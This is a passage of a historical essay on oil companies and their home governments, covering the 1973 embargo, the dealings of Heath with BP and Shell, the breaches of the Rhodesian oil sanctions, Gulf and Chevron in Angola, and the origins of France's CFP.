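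Washington could also have ordered Aramco's owners to defy the king, though there is little sign that anyone tried. Such an order would have achieved little, because Saudi Arabia could have taken over Aramco and continued the embargo, leaving the Americans without the company as well as the oil.

### Fuel for the navy

The ban on military fuel was serious because in 1970 the Gulf states had supplied 89 per cent of the oil that American forces used in Southeast Asia. The Pentagon raised the matter with the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani. A chronology of the talks by Saunders (1974), a National Security Council official, in *Saudi Position on Lifting the Oil Embargo*, records that on 7 December Yamani promised William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, to arrange an extra 100,000 barrels a day for the Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean.

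Three weeks later Yamani told James Akins, by then the American ambassador to Saudi Arabia, that he had made Clements no definite commitment. The king had reacted badly to the idea at first. When Yamani raised it again and explained what the American forces needed, the king did not respond, and Yamani took his silence as consent. Yamani was now working with Aramco to supply the Sixth Fleet and the Seventh, in the Pacific, but no other American forces.

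This could work only if very few people knew. Akins (1974) reported on 21 January how the secret got out, in *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State*. The only Saudis who knew were Yamani, his deputy Prince Saud, and the king. Yamani had told Jungers of the decision in Saud's presence and asked that all the transfers take place outside Saudi Arabia so that no books in the country would show them.

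Jungers instead called in the oil ministry's staff in Dhahran, told them that Yamani had ordered fuel for the American fleet, and instructed them to handle the deliveries. They said there was no such order. One of them flew to Europe to ask Yamani, who promptly denied giving one, and the deliveries stopped. Yamani was furious and summoned Jungers to Madrid, where Jungers admitted his mistake.

In his memoirs, however, Jungers describes a successful delivery. A tanker loaded jet fuel in Bahrain and transferred it far out at sea to a second ship, which took it to the Pacific fleet. This delivery may have happened before the arrangement collapsed, in which case both accounts are true.

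Akins thought Jungers was an excellent technician with little political sense. He complained that Aramco had not told the embassy that the deliveries had stopped, and suspected the company might be hiding the blunder until the embargo ended. He expected the embargo to end the next day, but it lasted until March. A second telegram suggested Aramco's leaders might have known about the stoppage for more than a week.

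Aramco was willing to supply the US Navy with fuel only after Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, gave permission. The American government had negotiated with him for the fuel, and when he withdrew his permission, the company stopped deliveries without telling the American ambassador. Jungers, the head of Aramco, had treated a secret favour as an ordinary order, perhaps because he was by then used to Saudi officials checking every cargo.

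### What Whitehall knew about oil

Britain was in a better position than the United States. The Arab states classed it as a friendly country, so it was supposed to get as much oil as it had on average in the first nine months of 1973. But companies rather than Arab governments delivered the oil, and the British government knew little about the companies' business except what BP and Shell told it.

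The British government's dependence on BP and Shell had a long history. Oil policy belonged to three departments, the Treasury, the Ministry of Power and the Foreign Office, and Kuiken found that none of them had enough technical knowledge to make decisions on its own. In 1958, after the Suez crisis and a revolution in Iraq, officials reviewed the policy with the two companies' help. They decided to seek closer contact with the companies instead of building their own expertise. From 1959 senior civil servants met the leaders of BP and Shell in secret every month. These meetings, code-named "tea parties", served mainly to pass on the companies' latest intelligence from the Middle East.

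This gave the companies influence as well as goodwill. The three departments wanted different things from the oil industry, and when they could not agree, they often adopted the companies' position as a compromise. The departments' reviews during the 1960s all concluded that existing policy was the best available.

After his election in 1970, Heath set up a think tank in the Cabinet Office, the Central Policy Review Staff, because he wanted better advice. He put Lord Rothschild, who had recently retired from Shell, in charge. The government also consulted Walter Levy, an American oil analyst, but kept this quiet to avoid damaging Levy's relations with the oil companies. In June 1973 Levy told British ministers and officials that the companies had no choice but to become more and more subservient to the producing countries, because their profits and property depended on it.

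By then a Cabinet committee had spent a year on oil policy, and its early work had relied on detailed questionnaires that BP and Shell filled in. In January 1973 it reported that the government would have to recruit highly skilled staff if it wanted to direct the companies. Even with such staff, the committee thought, the government might not negotiate any better than the companies did. It recommended leaving most of the bargaining with OPEC to them.

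Shell also influenced what officials expected. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, describes how its planners replaced some of their numerical forecasts with scenarios, descriptions of several possible futures. In September 1972 one of them, Pierre Wack, warned Shell's managers of a break in oil supplies, probably around 1975. Shell then presented this "crisis" scenario to the governments of consuming countries and proposed using energy less wastefully. Turnbull argues that the company hoped this would discourage governments from nationalising oil or interfering in its business, and that former and seconded oil company staff brought its ideas into Heath's government.

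However, the warning was sound, and officials would have been foolish to ignore it because of its source. A background at Shell also did not guarantee sympathy for the company, as Rothschild showed that winter when he argued vehemently against his former employers.

### The meeting at Chequers

On the evening of Sunday 21 October, Heath summoned Sir Eric Drake of BP and Frank McFadzean, who chaired Shell's British arm, to his country house, Chequers. Coal miners had been limiting their output since the summer, so he badly needed oil for the power stations. BP and Shell handled many times as much oil as Britain used. He must have thought that if they gave Britain its full supply and spread the shortage among their other customers, those customers would hardly notice.

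His officials had advised against asking. On 4 October Drake had told them that countries without a major of their own, such as West Germany, feared that London and Washington would make their companies favour the home market. He thought it important to make the companies' independence "absolutely clear". On 12 October the Department of Trade and Industry warned ministers that using BP and Shell in this way would undermine them as international companies, could cost Britain heavily in foreign earnings, and could provoke retaliation against the companies' property abroad.

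There are two accounts of the meeting. According to the official note, which Kuiken quotes, Heath asked whether it was "really impossible" to meet all Britain's reasonable needs. The two chairmen replied that they could do this only if the government invoked force majeure, the legal principle that excuses a firm from contracts it cannot keep because of something beyond its control, such as a government order. Heath refused because doing so would show the world that Britain had put itself ahead of its allies.

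Sampson, who spoke to Drake afterwards, gives a more dramatic account of what Drake called BP's first showdown with the government. Heath insisted that the companies must not cut Britain's supplies, and angrily reminded Drake that the government owned half of BP. The oilmen said that they would risk expropriation abroad if they treated foreign customers unfairly. Drake, who had taken legal advice, said that he could obey only if Heath told him in writing which other countries should get less oil, and Heath backed down.

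Drake had an obvious reason to portray himself as standing firm, but in both versions the companies would favour Britain only if ministers openly took responsibility for it. Heath wanted the oil without giving the order. BP never received an instruction at Chequers, so it did not disobey one. Heath saw it differently, and in his memoirs he still complained of the "obstinate and unyielding reluctance of these magnates".

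BP then secretly did some of what he wanted. On 25 October Drake told officials that he had diverted between 800,000 and a million tons of crude to Britain, about three days' supply. BP had used Kuwait's ban on exports to the Netherlands to redirect the oil, which under the companies' own rules it should have shared among all its customers. Drake said that the diversion had cost BP about £3 million and asked for the strictest confidence. This suggests that his objection at Chequers was mainly to being seen to favour Britain. Secrecy gave BP some of the protection against foreign customers and governments that a written order would have provided.

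Heath was not satisfied with three days' oil. On 29 October he told ministers that BP must not defy the producing states by cutting supplies to a friendly country, and that the government's director on the board should intervene if necessary. He was in effect asking BP to follow the Arab list more closely, an odd position for a British prime minister. The threat was also weak, because the government could not use the veto described in the Bradbury letter to make BP send tankers to Britain.

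In November Sir John Hunt, the Cabinet Secretary, suggested that the government make a stronger threat, to demand a larger share of North Sea oil revenue and control where the oil went. But one of Rothschild's staff objected that Britain wanted BP and Shell to win a large share of the next North Sea licences. As in Washington in the 1940s, punishing the oil companies would also have damaged something the government wanted from them.

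The companies argued that the government had caused part of Britain's shortage. Price controls had made British oil products the cheapest in Europe, and fuel oil cost about half as much as in France or West Germany. Smaller companies were therefore sending oil meant for Britain to the Continent. Drake told officials that higher prices would bring in more oil. He was not a neutral adviser on this point, because BP had been asking for higher prices since well before the war. But Rothschild had told Heath much the same the day before the Chequers meeting, reporting that British refineries were exporting at an unparalleled rate, partly because prices were higher abroad. Heath did not want to raise the price of oil while he was negotiating with the miners, who could have used it to justify a larger pay claim.

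Britain's oil shortfall in the last two months of 1973 was about 10 per cent, less than ministers had feared. At the end of November the Department of Trade and Industry, usually the companies' strongest supporter in Whitehall, reported that BP was the only oil company the government could control. Doing so would mean interfering with BP's freedom to operate, which would affect its standing as an international company. The department added that it was unclear how much that mattered.

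### Sharing the shortage

The companies divided the oil by a rule they called "equal misery", which meant that each customer would lose about the same proportion of its supply, whatever the Arab states thought of its government. The companies had helped to share out shortages in a similar way during the Suez crisis of 1956 and a brief Arab embargo in 1967.

The oil companies would have preferred governments to decide how to share the oil. Some had said so in the months before the war, but the consuming countries could not agree on how to measure a fair share. Japan, which had almost no oil of its own, wanted shares based on each economy's overall needs, while the United States, which produced most of what it used, wanted them based on imports.

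An example shows why this mattered. Suppose one country uses 100 barrels a day and imports all of them, while another uses 300 and imports 100. Together they must give up 40 barrels a day. If they divide the loss in proportion to imports, each gives up 20, which is a fifth of the first country's oil but a fifteenth of the second's. If they divide it in proportion to total use, the first gives up 10 and the second 30, so each loses a tenth.

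The European members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had an emergency sharing plan, which had worked well in 1956. West Germany wanted to use it. Britain and France refused because the plan would have sent oil to the Dutch and might have ended their own status as friends of the Arabs. That left the companies to share out the oil.

Exxon allocated its oil from the 25th floor of its Manhattan headquarters, where a computer system tracked five hundred tankers sailing between sixty-five countries. When Sampson asked one of the managers whether he had felt that he was ruling the world, the man replied, "No, the world was ruling us." Exxon's regional presidents watched for any sign of unfairness to their own areas, and some flew to New York to complain to the board.

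The companies could obey the embargo and still supply the countries it targeted. Suppose one tanker is due to sail from Kuwait to Rotterdam and another from Nigeria to Southampton. The company swaps their destinations, so the Kuwaiti oil goes to Britain and the Nigerian oil goes to the Netherlands. Each exporter allows the new delivery, every certificate is accurate, and both countries still get their oil.

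Shell did this for the Netherlands on a large scale. It trebled deliveries there from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, and according to a paper it later gave the Dutch parliament, the country suffered no more than the average cutback. Shell was defending its own conduct, but Stobaugh came to a similar conclusion, saying that in the Dutch case the companies "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent". One chief executive boasted to Sampson that the companies had saved the world from being dictated to, and called it intolerable that small countries should change the foreign policy of big ones.

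The companies did less for the United States. The loss of Arab oil reduced total American supplies by 7.4 per cent. Iran did not join the embargo, but American imports from Iran rose only from 200,000 to 400,000 barrels a day, replacing about a sixth of the lost Arab oil. Sampson says that the companies did not dare favour their own country at the expense of others, and that the United States lost a rather larger share of its oil than those other countries did.

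New government rules may have been another reason. They made large firms sell crude oil to their rivals in the United States, so a company that imported more might have to sell some of it to them. Time's *Supply* reports a claim by a spokesman for Phillips Petroleum, a smaller American company, that several large firms were holding back imports because of the rules. Oil company chiefs would not admit to diverting unusually large amounts to Europe or Japan.

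The American loss was still close to the average. According to figures Kuiken cites, the Arab cuts removed about 9 per cent of the oil available outside the communist countries. The embargo on particular countries therefore did much less harm than the general cut in production, which left less oil for everyone and could not be offset by rerouting. A Saudi official could see that no Saudi oil was reaching New York or Rotterdam, but other oil was going there instead.

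The Arab producers eased the restrictions on Europe by the end of 1973 and lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974, so the companies never had to find out how long they could keep spreading the shortage equally. If the cuts had deepened, the companies would have had to choose between leaving Europe seriously short and sending it Venezuelan oil that usually went to the United States.

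### The charge of disloyalty

Americans meanwhile queued for petrol and read about record profits. Exxon made $2.5 billion in 1973, more than any corporation had ever made in a year. The companies pointed out that 1972 had been a poor year and that the dollar had fallen. But higher oil prices had also raised their profit on crude and the value of the oil they had in storage. Opinion polls showed that Americans blamed the companies more than the Arab states.

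Senator Henry Jackson, a strong supporter of Israel, asked whether the oil companies were hiding oil to push up prices, but his hearings soon fizzled out. The Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, chaired by Senator Frank Church, conducted a more thorough inquiry. Church opened its oil hearings on 30 January 1974 by comparing the companies to sovereign states. In a speech the month before, which Sampson quotes, he had urged Americans to question whether everything that helped the oil companies also helped the country.

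Critics charged that American companies had served a foreign power against their own country. The companies had lobbied for Faisal, policed his embargo and then declined to give the United States first claim on the remaining oil. John McCloy, the majors' lawyer, replied that the October war had caused the crisis, and that the United States had benefited, perhaps more than any other country, from the companies' presence in the Middle East. Church answered that the trouble went back to the dominance of a few companies, which the government had encouraged.

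Shell's executives addressed the question of loyalty more directly. Gerry Wagner, its Dutch chairman, said on television that choosing which countries should go short was "a public responsibility" that oil companies could not carry. Geoffrey Chandler, who handled Shell's relations with the British government, told the BBC that it would be suicide for an international group to do anything except share equally. He said the companies had been left with the responsibility because there was no international agreement.

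Their argument is strong on how the oil was shared. Britain and France had blocked the only existing plan for sharing it, and Heath had declined to name the countries that should suffer for Britain's sake. The companies acted independently in dividing the oil, partly because no government wanted the job. But the argument does not cover the lobbying. Government indecision did not force Chevron to write to its shareholders about the Arab cause. Faisal's threat to take the company's oil is a better explanation. It makes the letter understandable, but does not make it a service to the United States.

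Chandler also claimed that if small companies and state companies had controlled the oil, consuming countries would have fought each other for it. The auctions that winter, at which Nigeria and Iran sold some oil directly, support him. When the posted price was a little over $5 a barrel, buyers paid $16, then $17 and finally $22.60. Stobaugh was also right about the four companies in Saudi Arabia. The majors' control of the trade made the embargo easier to impose and the loss easier to spread afterward.

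Congress considered nearly 800 energy bills that winter, but only eight had become law by July 1974. Jackson wanted the government to appoint a director to the board of each international oil company, much as Britain did at BP, though that arrangement had been little help to Heath. In November 1974 the consuming countries agreed on a plan to share oil in a future embargo through a new International Energy Agency, but France did not join.

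## Oil for Rhodesia and Angola against home-government policy

At Chequers in 1973, Edward Heath refused to give BP a written order to favour Britain. An earlier British government had gone much further in 1965 by making it a crime for British subjects to send oil to Rhodesia. Subsidiaries of Shell and of BP, which was about half state-owned, still supplied Rhodesia, directly or indirectly, for most of the next thirteen years. The US government never banned dealings with Angola, but in 1975 it pressed Gulf Oil to stop paying taxes to a movement that the CIA was trying to defeat, and Gulf stopped.

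### The ban and the open route

In November 1965 Ian Smith's white-minority government in Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence to avoid majority rule. On 17 December Britain forbade British subjects to export petroleum to Rhodesia and forbade anyone to import it there (Hansard, *Southern Rhodesia (Petroleum) Order 1965*, 1965). Ministers had ruled out force and hoped that an oil shortage would end the rebellion quickly.

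Rhodesia had no coast, so its crude oil came by tanker to Beira, in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique, and then by pipeline to Rhodesia's only refinery, at Umtali. In Hansard (1978), David Owen, by then Foreign Secretary, says that no oil entered Beira after 17 December and none reached the refinery after the end of the month. Rhodesia then bought refined fuel, which came first from South Africa and later through Lourenço Marques, a port in southern Mozambique. Neither Portugal nor South Africa would apply the sanctions.

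The Royal Navy patrolled off Beira from April 1966 until June 1975. Denis Healey, the Defence Secretary, called the patrol 100 per cent effective at its purpose of stopping crude oil from arriving at Beira (Hansard, 1967). When a member asked about allegations that British-owned companies were conniving at breaches of the embargo, he replied that this was "quite another matter". Military Wiki's *Beira Patrol* puts the eventual cost at about £100 million and says 76 ships took part. Mobley (2002), in *The Beira Patrol*, calls the operation ineffective and burdensome, and says the forces could not get out of it for nine years. Owen said the ships stayed because withdrawing them would have reopened the cheapest route and looked like recognition of Smith's government.

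Ministers considered blockading Lourenço Marques as well, in July 1967 and again in March 1968. The port also served South Africa's Transvaal province, Botswana and Swaziland, so the navy would have had to ration oil instead of stopping it. Harold Wilson, prime minister at the time, later told the Commons that the Beira patrol took five frigates and that Lourenço Marques would have needed another seventeen (Wilson 1978, *Harold Wilson*). South Africa used five million tons of oil a year and Rhodesia 400,000, so South Africa could easily have spared what Rhodesia needed. The government had also decided that Britain would not face an economic confrontation with South Africa alone, and it held to this more firmly after it had to devalue the pound in November 1967.

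### The exchange with Total

Until late 1967, ministers mostly blamed the French company CFP, which sold under the name Total. The Portuguese said British companies were involved too, but Shell and BP denied it. In fact, some of the fuel came through Shell Mozambique, which was registered in Britain despite its name, so the 1965 order applied to it.

George Thomson, the Commonwealth Secretary, met senior executives of Shell and BP in February 1968. He gave his account to the House of Lords ten years later, as recorded in Hansard's *Southern Rhodesia Act 1965 (Continuation) Order 1978* (1978). The government insisted that any British oil landed at Lourenço Marques must go straight to South Africa. The companies did this through an exchange in which Total supplied the Rhodesian buyers, and Shell and BP compensated Total in South Africa.

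Suppose Shell Mozambique had been selling 1,000 tons a month that ended up in Rhodesia. Total now sells those 1,000 tons, and in exchange the South African subsidiaries of Shell and BP give Total 1,000 tons for its customers in South Africa. Rhodesia still gets as much oil and each group still sells as much, but Shell Mozambique no longer sells anything to Rhodesia. Thomson pointed out that such exchanges were a normal part of the oil trade, and that the companies had used them to keep the Netherlands supplied during the Arab embargo.

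Britain meanwhile kept asking France to stop Total's deliveries. Wilson had raised the matter with President de Gaulle in June 1967, and Thomson recalled several later approaches, none of which worked. After February 1968, British diplomats were objecting to deliveries Total was making partly on behalf of two British companies. No one in the Lords debate knew of France holding an inquiry of its own.

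The British politicians involved later disagreed about who had known of the exchange. On 5 March 1968 a minister told the House of Lords that the British companies "themselves" were not supplying Rhodesia. Ten days later Thomson's office wrote to Wilson that a good deal of Rhodesia's oil came from products that French, British and American companies had delivered to Lourenço Marques. The letter, which Wilson ticked to show that he had read it, did not mention the exchange. In May the companies gave an official at the fuel ministry much more detail. According to the companies' record of the conversation, which Wilson quoted, neither they nor the government "would wish to be too much involved with the details".

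On 6 February 1969 the companies explained the exchange to Thomson, who was chairing a meeting for the absent Foreign Secretary. He later said he had regarded it as a "repugnant necessity". A copy of the minutes went to Wilson's office, but Wilson said he never saw it and that nobody mentioned the exchange in Cabinet. In an account on Insider Zim, Owen writes that the companies had revealed the exchange in full in 1968, while Thomson thought the 1969 meeting was the first recorded confirmation to ministers. Both may be right, if the official who heard the details in May kept them to himself.

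Wilson's denial may also be true, but it matters less than he suggested. The minister who chaired the meeting understood the arrangement, and the government did not ask the companies to end it. Ministers wanted British firms out of the direct trade without losing British property in South Africa, and the exchange met both aims. From 1968 to 1971 Shell and BP were therefore doing roughly what the government had asked, though the exchange made no difference to Rhodesia.

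### After 1971

The exchange lapsed in 1971, and Shell Mozambique went back to supplying Rhodesia directly without anyone telling the British government. The companies' head offices in London apparently found out only in 1974, and they did not tell the government either.

Officials were badly placed to discover it themselves. Wilson recalled that the fuel ministry had three under-secretaries and five assistant secretaries for all its oil work, and that one of them joined BP in 1970. The Conservatives took office that year. Both Heath and his Foreign Secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, said they had never learned of the exchange, so they were unlikely to have noticed that it had ended.

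This is the clearest case of defiance over Rhodesia. A British company was apparently breaking British law, and from 1974 executives in London knew it and kept quiet. It is less clear who made the decision. The Spectator (1978) noted that the official inquiry repeatedly blamed only one man by name, a Mr Walker, who managed Shell and BP's joint interests in southern Africa. In the magazine's view, he was a convenient scapegoat because he was a foreigner. But in a written submission on Shell and BP held by AAM Archives, even campaigners against the trade did not accuse the London head offices of direct involvement.

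In March 1976 newly independent Mozambique closed its border with Rhodesia. SASOL, South Africa's state oil company, took over the Rhodesian orders that the Shell and BP subsidiaries had been filling. In return the subsidiaries could sell more to their own customers in part of South Africa, under a formula that took account of their past sales to Rhodesia. They thus still profited from the trade without handling the oil. That September the British government assured the United Nations that neither Shell nor BP, nor any company in which they had an interest, had supplied Rhodesia.

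In June 1976 campaigners in New York published seventeen secret documents from Mobil. According to a pamphlet in AAM Archives, the documents showed that Mobil's South African subsidiary had set up a "paper-chase" to supply Rhodesia. Roland "Tiny" Rowland also accused the oil companies. His company, Lonrho, had a stake in the idle Beira pipeline and was suing them. In 1977 Owen appointed Thomas Bingham, a leading barrister, to investigate.

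### The Bingham report

The government published the report in September 1978. According to a newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, its main finding was that Shell and BP had supplied half of Rhodesia's oil since 1965. That half presumably includes the oil that Total delivered in exchange for theirs. Bingham stressed that he was describing facts "now known", many of which the companies' London offices had not known at the time. He also rejected the suspicion that the companies had consciously exaggerated the danger of a confrontation with South Africa.

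A month later the Sunday Times reported that BP's South African affiliate had stayed in the SASOL arrangement until 15 September, four days before the report appeared. BP first denied this, then admitted it (*BP says it sold Smith oil*, Papers Past).

The Commons voted by more than two to one for a further inquiry, this time into whether anyone had misled ministers or Parliament, but the Lords rejected it by a large majority. The main speech against it in Hansard's *Special Commission on Oil Sanctions* came from Lord Hailsham, a Conservative former Lord Chancellor. He called the plan, which would have given the investigators access to Cabinet papers, a "constitutional enormity".

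The Director of Public Prosecutions considered whether to prosecute. On 19 December 1979, two days before the agreement that ended the Rhodesian war was signed, Hailsham, again Lord Chancellor, read out the Director's reasons for dropping the case, which Hansard (1979) gives in full. The companies had more than 20,000 files, at least 14,000 of them probably relevant. A trial was unlikely to start within four years and might last twelve months. British courts could not compel witnesses from abroad to attend, and some of the men at the centre of the operation had died.

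The Director also reported that the companies seemed to have taken the meetings of 1968 and 1969 as tacit, if not express, approval of the exchange. Even if the prosecution charged only offences committed after 1971, the defence would go back over everything since 1966. His lawyers thought a jury might not convict people who believed the authorities had agreed to what they were doing.

Lord Elwyn-Jones, Hailsham's Labour predecessor, was troubled that the decision seemed to rest on expense, time and convenience. The Liberal Lord Wigoder said that at least half of all long fraud cases raised the same difficulties. Their objection was reasonable as far as the files and the delay were concerned, but the argument that the government had consented was more serious. It was a poor defence on the facts, because ministers had accepted an exchange that kept Shell Mozambique out of the trade, and nobody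 in government had agreed to let it back in. A jury might still have accepted it, so by quietly tolerating the exchange, ministers had made it harder to punish what came after.

### What a subsidiary could claim

Thomson defended the exchange mainly by arguing that Britain had no power to stop it. Two South African companies had made the agreement under South African law. The parent companies feared that South Africa would seize their subsidiaries if they broke their contracts, and the Director accepted that local law could punish a firm or its officials for refusing to supply oil on demand. On this view, a South African subsidiary of Shell had to obey South African law even if the British government objected.

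The argument does not cover everything the two groups did. It did not excuse the British companies Shell Mozambique and BP Trading, the latter of which, Owen said, had made three sales of naphtha, a light oil product, to SASOL or its presumed brokers in 1978. The South African subsidiaries could more plausibly claim that they could not refuse a customer, but it is hard to see how any law obliged them to accept compensation from SASOL for their lost Rhodesian business.

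A subsidiary's owner can usually replace its managers, even where the owner's government has no jurisdiction. Politicsweb's *BP in SA in the final decade of apartheid* says that BP's London board tacitly approved "cosmetic" arrangements in South Africa, which reflected the "alleged" autonomy of local managers. If that is right, a board that included two government directors approved the arrangements.

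The head offices had considerable influence over their subsidiaries, as their response to Owen showed in 1978. When he learned of the SASOL arrangement from Bingham's report, he told Shell and BP that it was incompatible with the spirit of their assurances, and they soon reported that their subsidiaries had left it. He then gave both groups formal notice that none of their companies should help to supply Rhodesia, even by sharing a market with a firm that did, and that they had to tell the government at once if a subsidiary had difficulty. By November South Africa had taken no open action against either group.

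Thomson replied that this proved little about 1968, when South Africa was under less international pressure and might have carried out its threats. That is possible, since nobody had tested them. But Owen got the arrangement stopped without a new law, so London could evidently control a South African subsidiary when ministers asked plainly and the head office wanted to comply.

Thomson also argued that a British withdrawal would not have cut Rhodesia's supply "by a barrel". The evidence largely supports him. Bingham quoted a BP employee's memorandum saying that Esso had offered in 1970 to supply the whole Rhodesian market at a heavy discount. Two researchers, Bailey and Rivers, told the Commonwealth that Smith's government would collapse within months without oil. But cutting off Rhodesia's oil would have required South Africa to run short as well, and South Africa had large stocks and was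 making some oil from coal. The sanctions had some effect in the early years. Lord Garner, formerly the senior official at the Commonwealth Relations Office, noted that Rhodesia's oil imports did not exceed their pre-rebellion level until 1970.

### Gulf in Cabinda

Cabinda is a small province of Angola, cut off from the rest by a strip of what was then Zaire. Gulf began exploring off its coast in 1957, under Portuguese rule. By 1975 it was pumping 150,000 barrels a day and paying about $10 a barrel in taxes and royalties, or $1.5 million a day.

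As the Portuguese left that year, three movements fought for control of the country. The Soviet Union and Cuba backed the MPLA, and President Ford decided to help its rivals in secret (Robb 2024, *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year*). In September and October, Gulf made its routine payments, totaling $116 million, to the official in Luanda who had collected them for the Portuguese. Time's *Oil Strange Bedfellows* reports that he turned out to be working for the MPLA, which took over the government in Luanda at independence in November. By then the CIA had spent or committed $33 million to help the MPLA's rivals, less than a third of what Gulf, an American company, had provided to the MPLA.

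It is unclear whether Gulf ignored any request by making these payments. Time reported that it stopped paying after several months of talks with the State Department, so it may already have known in October that officials were unhappy. Another $125 million was due by mid-January. In December Gulf put this money in escrow, where a third party would hold it until Angola had a government "recognized by the world community". Gulf also shut down production and moved some of its seventeen American staff to Zaire.

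Gulf said the war had made it impossible to keep working and that it did not want to support either side. Time magazine attributed the decision to pressure from the State Department. The fighting could explain why Gulf shut down, but not why it put its taxes in escrow, since it had been paying them during the same war only weeks before. The escrow account is therefore better evidence than the shutdown that Gulf was acting as an instrument of American policy.

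It also allowed Gulf to obey without openly breaking Angolan law. Gulf did not deny that it owed the tax, but said it did not know whom to pay. This was plausible in December 1975, when the MPLA's rivals had declared their own government. The South African subsidiaries of Shell and BP could not have made a similar argument, because nobody doubted who governed South Africa. Gulf still took a risk, since the MPLA controlled Cabinda and could have seized the wells.

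But the MPLA was winning the war, and Congress had cut off the CIA's money. In February 1976 the Ford administration told Gulf it could resume normal business, according to The Press' *Ford approves business links with Angola* (1976). The administration also released two Boeing airliners whose export licence it had revoked in November on national security grounds. Gulf resumed operations and its payments of about $500 million a year, Angola's largest source of revenue, to a government the United States still did not recognise. The administration had wanted Gulf to comply only for the few months when it still hoped the other side might win.

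### Chevron and the Cuban guards

Chevron acquired the Cabinda oil fields when it bought Gulf in 1984. Cuban troops helped guard the fields, and the oil paid for much of the Angolan government's war against UNITA, one of the movements the CIA had backed in 1975. South Africa was also supporting UNITA, and in May 1985 Angolan soldiers intercepted a party of South African commandos. Their captured captain said they had come to blow up Chevron's installations.

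That summer Congress repealed its ban on aid to the rebels, and in 1986 President Reagan began sending them weapons, including Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. An American company was now financing one side of the war while its government armed the other. Conservatives in Washington demanded that Chevron leave. Chester Crocker, the State Department's senior official for Africa, said publicly in January 1986 that the company should consider the national interest as well as its own.

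Crocker was expressing a hope, not giving an order. In the same month, Reagan ordered American companies to end their business in Libya, and the oil companies there had suspended operations by the middle of the year. He gave no such order about Angola. Crocker was trying to negotiate the departure of the Cuban troops with the same Angolan government that Chevron was paying, and a foreign company could have taken over the fields if Chevron had abandoned them. Chevron was acting independently, but it can hardly have been defying a government that could have ordered it out and chose not to. It was still pumping oil in Cabinda when the United States recognised the Angolan government in 1993.

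## France's two oil champions, 1924 to 1998

The British and American governments mostly dealt with oil companies that private investors had founded. After the First World War, France had a claim to a quarter of Iraq's oil but no French company to produce it, so the government created CFP, which later became Total. After the Second World War, it created a second company, which became Elf. Private shareholders owned most of CFP, and its managers came to think much like those of the majors. Critics have accused the managers of state-owned Elf of running French policy in Africa and using that role as cover to steal from the company.

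### A company for Iraqi oil

In December 1917 the French army was about to run out of petrol. Henry Bérenger, the senator who ran the government's oil committee, warned that the depots held enough for no more than three days of fighting like that at Verdun. The prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, cabled President Wilson, who called in the American oil companies, and three ships brought 30,000 tons before the end of the month. The historian Nouschi, who describes this crisis, adds that the Americans were less helpful after the war. France kept its wartime controls on fuel, and the president of Standard Oil of New Jersey threatened to stop deliveries unless France dropped them. Bérenger countered the threat by persuading Henri Deterding, the head of Shell, to promise to supply the whole French market if necessary.

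At San Remo in April 1920, Britain agreed to give France Deutsche Bank's former quarter share in what became the Iraq Petroleum Company. France left the Mosul region, where the oil was, to Britain. Shell expected to pump France's share and, according to the company history *Total SA*, took 51 per cent of a firm set up for the purpose. Raymond Poincaré, who became prime minister in 1922, would not let a foreign company control French oil. In September 1923 he asked the industrialist Ernest Mercier to create, in words quoted by Total, a "tool capable of carrying out a national oil policy". CFP was founded six months later.

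Poincaré did not want the state to own shares. Conlin (2018) explains in *From the Jaws of Defeat* that he turned to French banks and refiners for the money, but the main ones had ties to the foreign majors. The government therefore spread the shares as widely as it could, hoping that no major would get control. Nouschi nevertheless found that French subsidiaries of Standard Oil, Shell and Anglo-Persian held shares, including some reserved for French companies. In 1931 the state took a 35 per cent stake.

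The state's formal powers came from its 1924 and 1930 agreements with CFP. *Rapport d'information sur le rôle des compagnies pétrolières dans la politique internationale* (Aubert, Brana and Blum, 1999), a report by three members of the French parliament, describes the terms. The state handed over the German share and received seats on the board. Its representatives could suspend any decision of the board or the shareholders that affected foreign policy, defence or the control of the company. If the company objected, the dispute went to arbitration and, failing that, to the head of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Nobody ever formally used this procedure.

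As at Anglo-Persian, the government could block the company's actions but not compel them. But the British government had refused to bind itself in the Bradbury letter, whereas CFP had a contract and could appeal to someone outside the government. Thierry Desmarest, Total's chairman in the 1990s, told the three deputies that the state had interfered only a few times. It had twice imposed its own choice of chairman, and until 1990 it had blocked new share issues that would have diluted its stake, which slowed the company's growth.

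A 1928 law gave the government more bargaining power by making the oil trade a state monopoly. The government could then decide which companies to license to import, explore and produce, and it set selling prices every quarter. Officials could reward CFP with a larger share of the home market, or punish it by licensing a competitor to import more crude, which would leave CFP to find buyers abroad for its Iraqi oil. But Nouschi records that the government had to grant the foreign majors' subsidiaries a large share of imports. CFP could refine its Iraqi oil but not distribute it in France, so it made no profit on retail sales.

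### One company, two governments

CFP wanted Iraq to produce as much oil as possible, because it received Iraqi oil at cost and had to pay the much higher Gulf of Mexico price for any other oil. Its British and American partners had plenty of oil elsewhere and wanted Iraq to produce less. Blair (1977), in *Oil Companies Hold Down Production in Iraq*, describes how these partners kept Iraqi output low until 1972, over French objections.

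The partners also quarrelled about the route of a pipeline. The French wanted it to cross Syria and Lebanon, which France ruled under a League of Nations mandate, and the British wanted it to cross Palestine. Mercier met foreign ministry officials, and they agreed to press London together while CFP prepared a lawsuit. The Iraq Petroleum Company built both lines, and the French one reached Tripoli in Lebanon in 1934. CFP and the government wanted the same thing, so the episode is weak evidence of which would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

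In 1940 it became unclear which government CFP should obey. Mercier stayed in France under the Vichy regime. In August 1941, Conlin reports, the French reached an agreement under which CFP would keep its share of Iraqi oil while the Germans seized Shell's and Anglo-Iranian's shares. The agreement had no effect because British troops held Iraq and the British government had sequestered CFP's shares. In 1943 another CFP executive, René de Montaigu, opened an office in Algiers under the Free French. He declared before the British consul in Lisbon that if he got control of the company, he would not obey orders from Paris. The British kept CFP's shares until February 1945.

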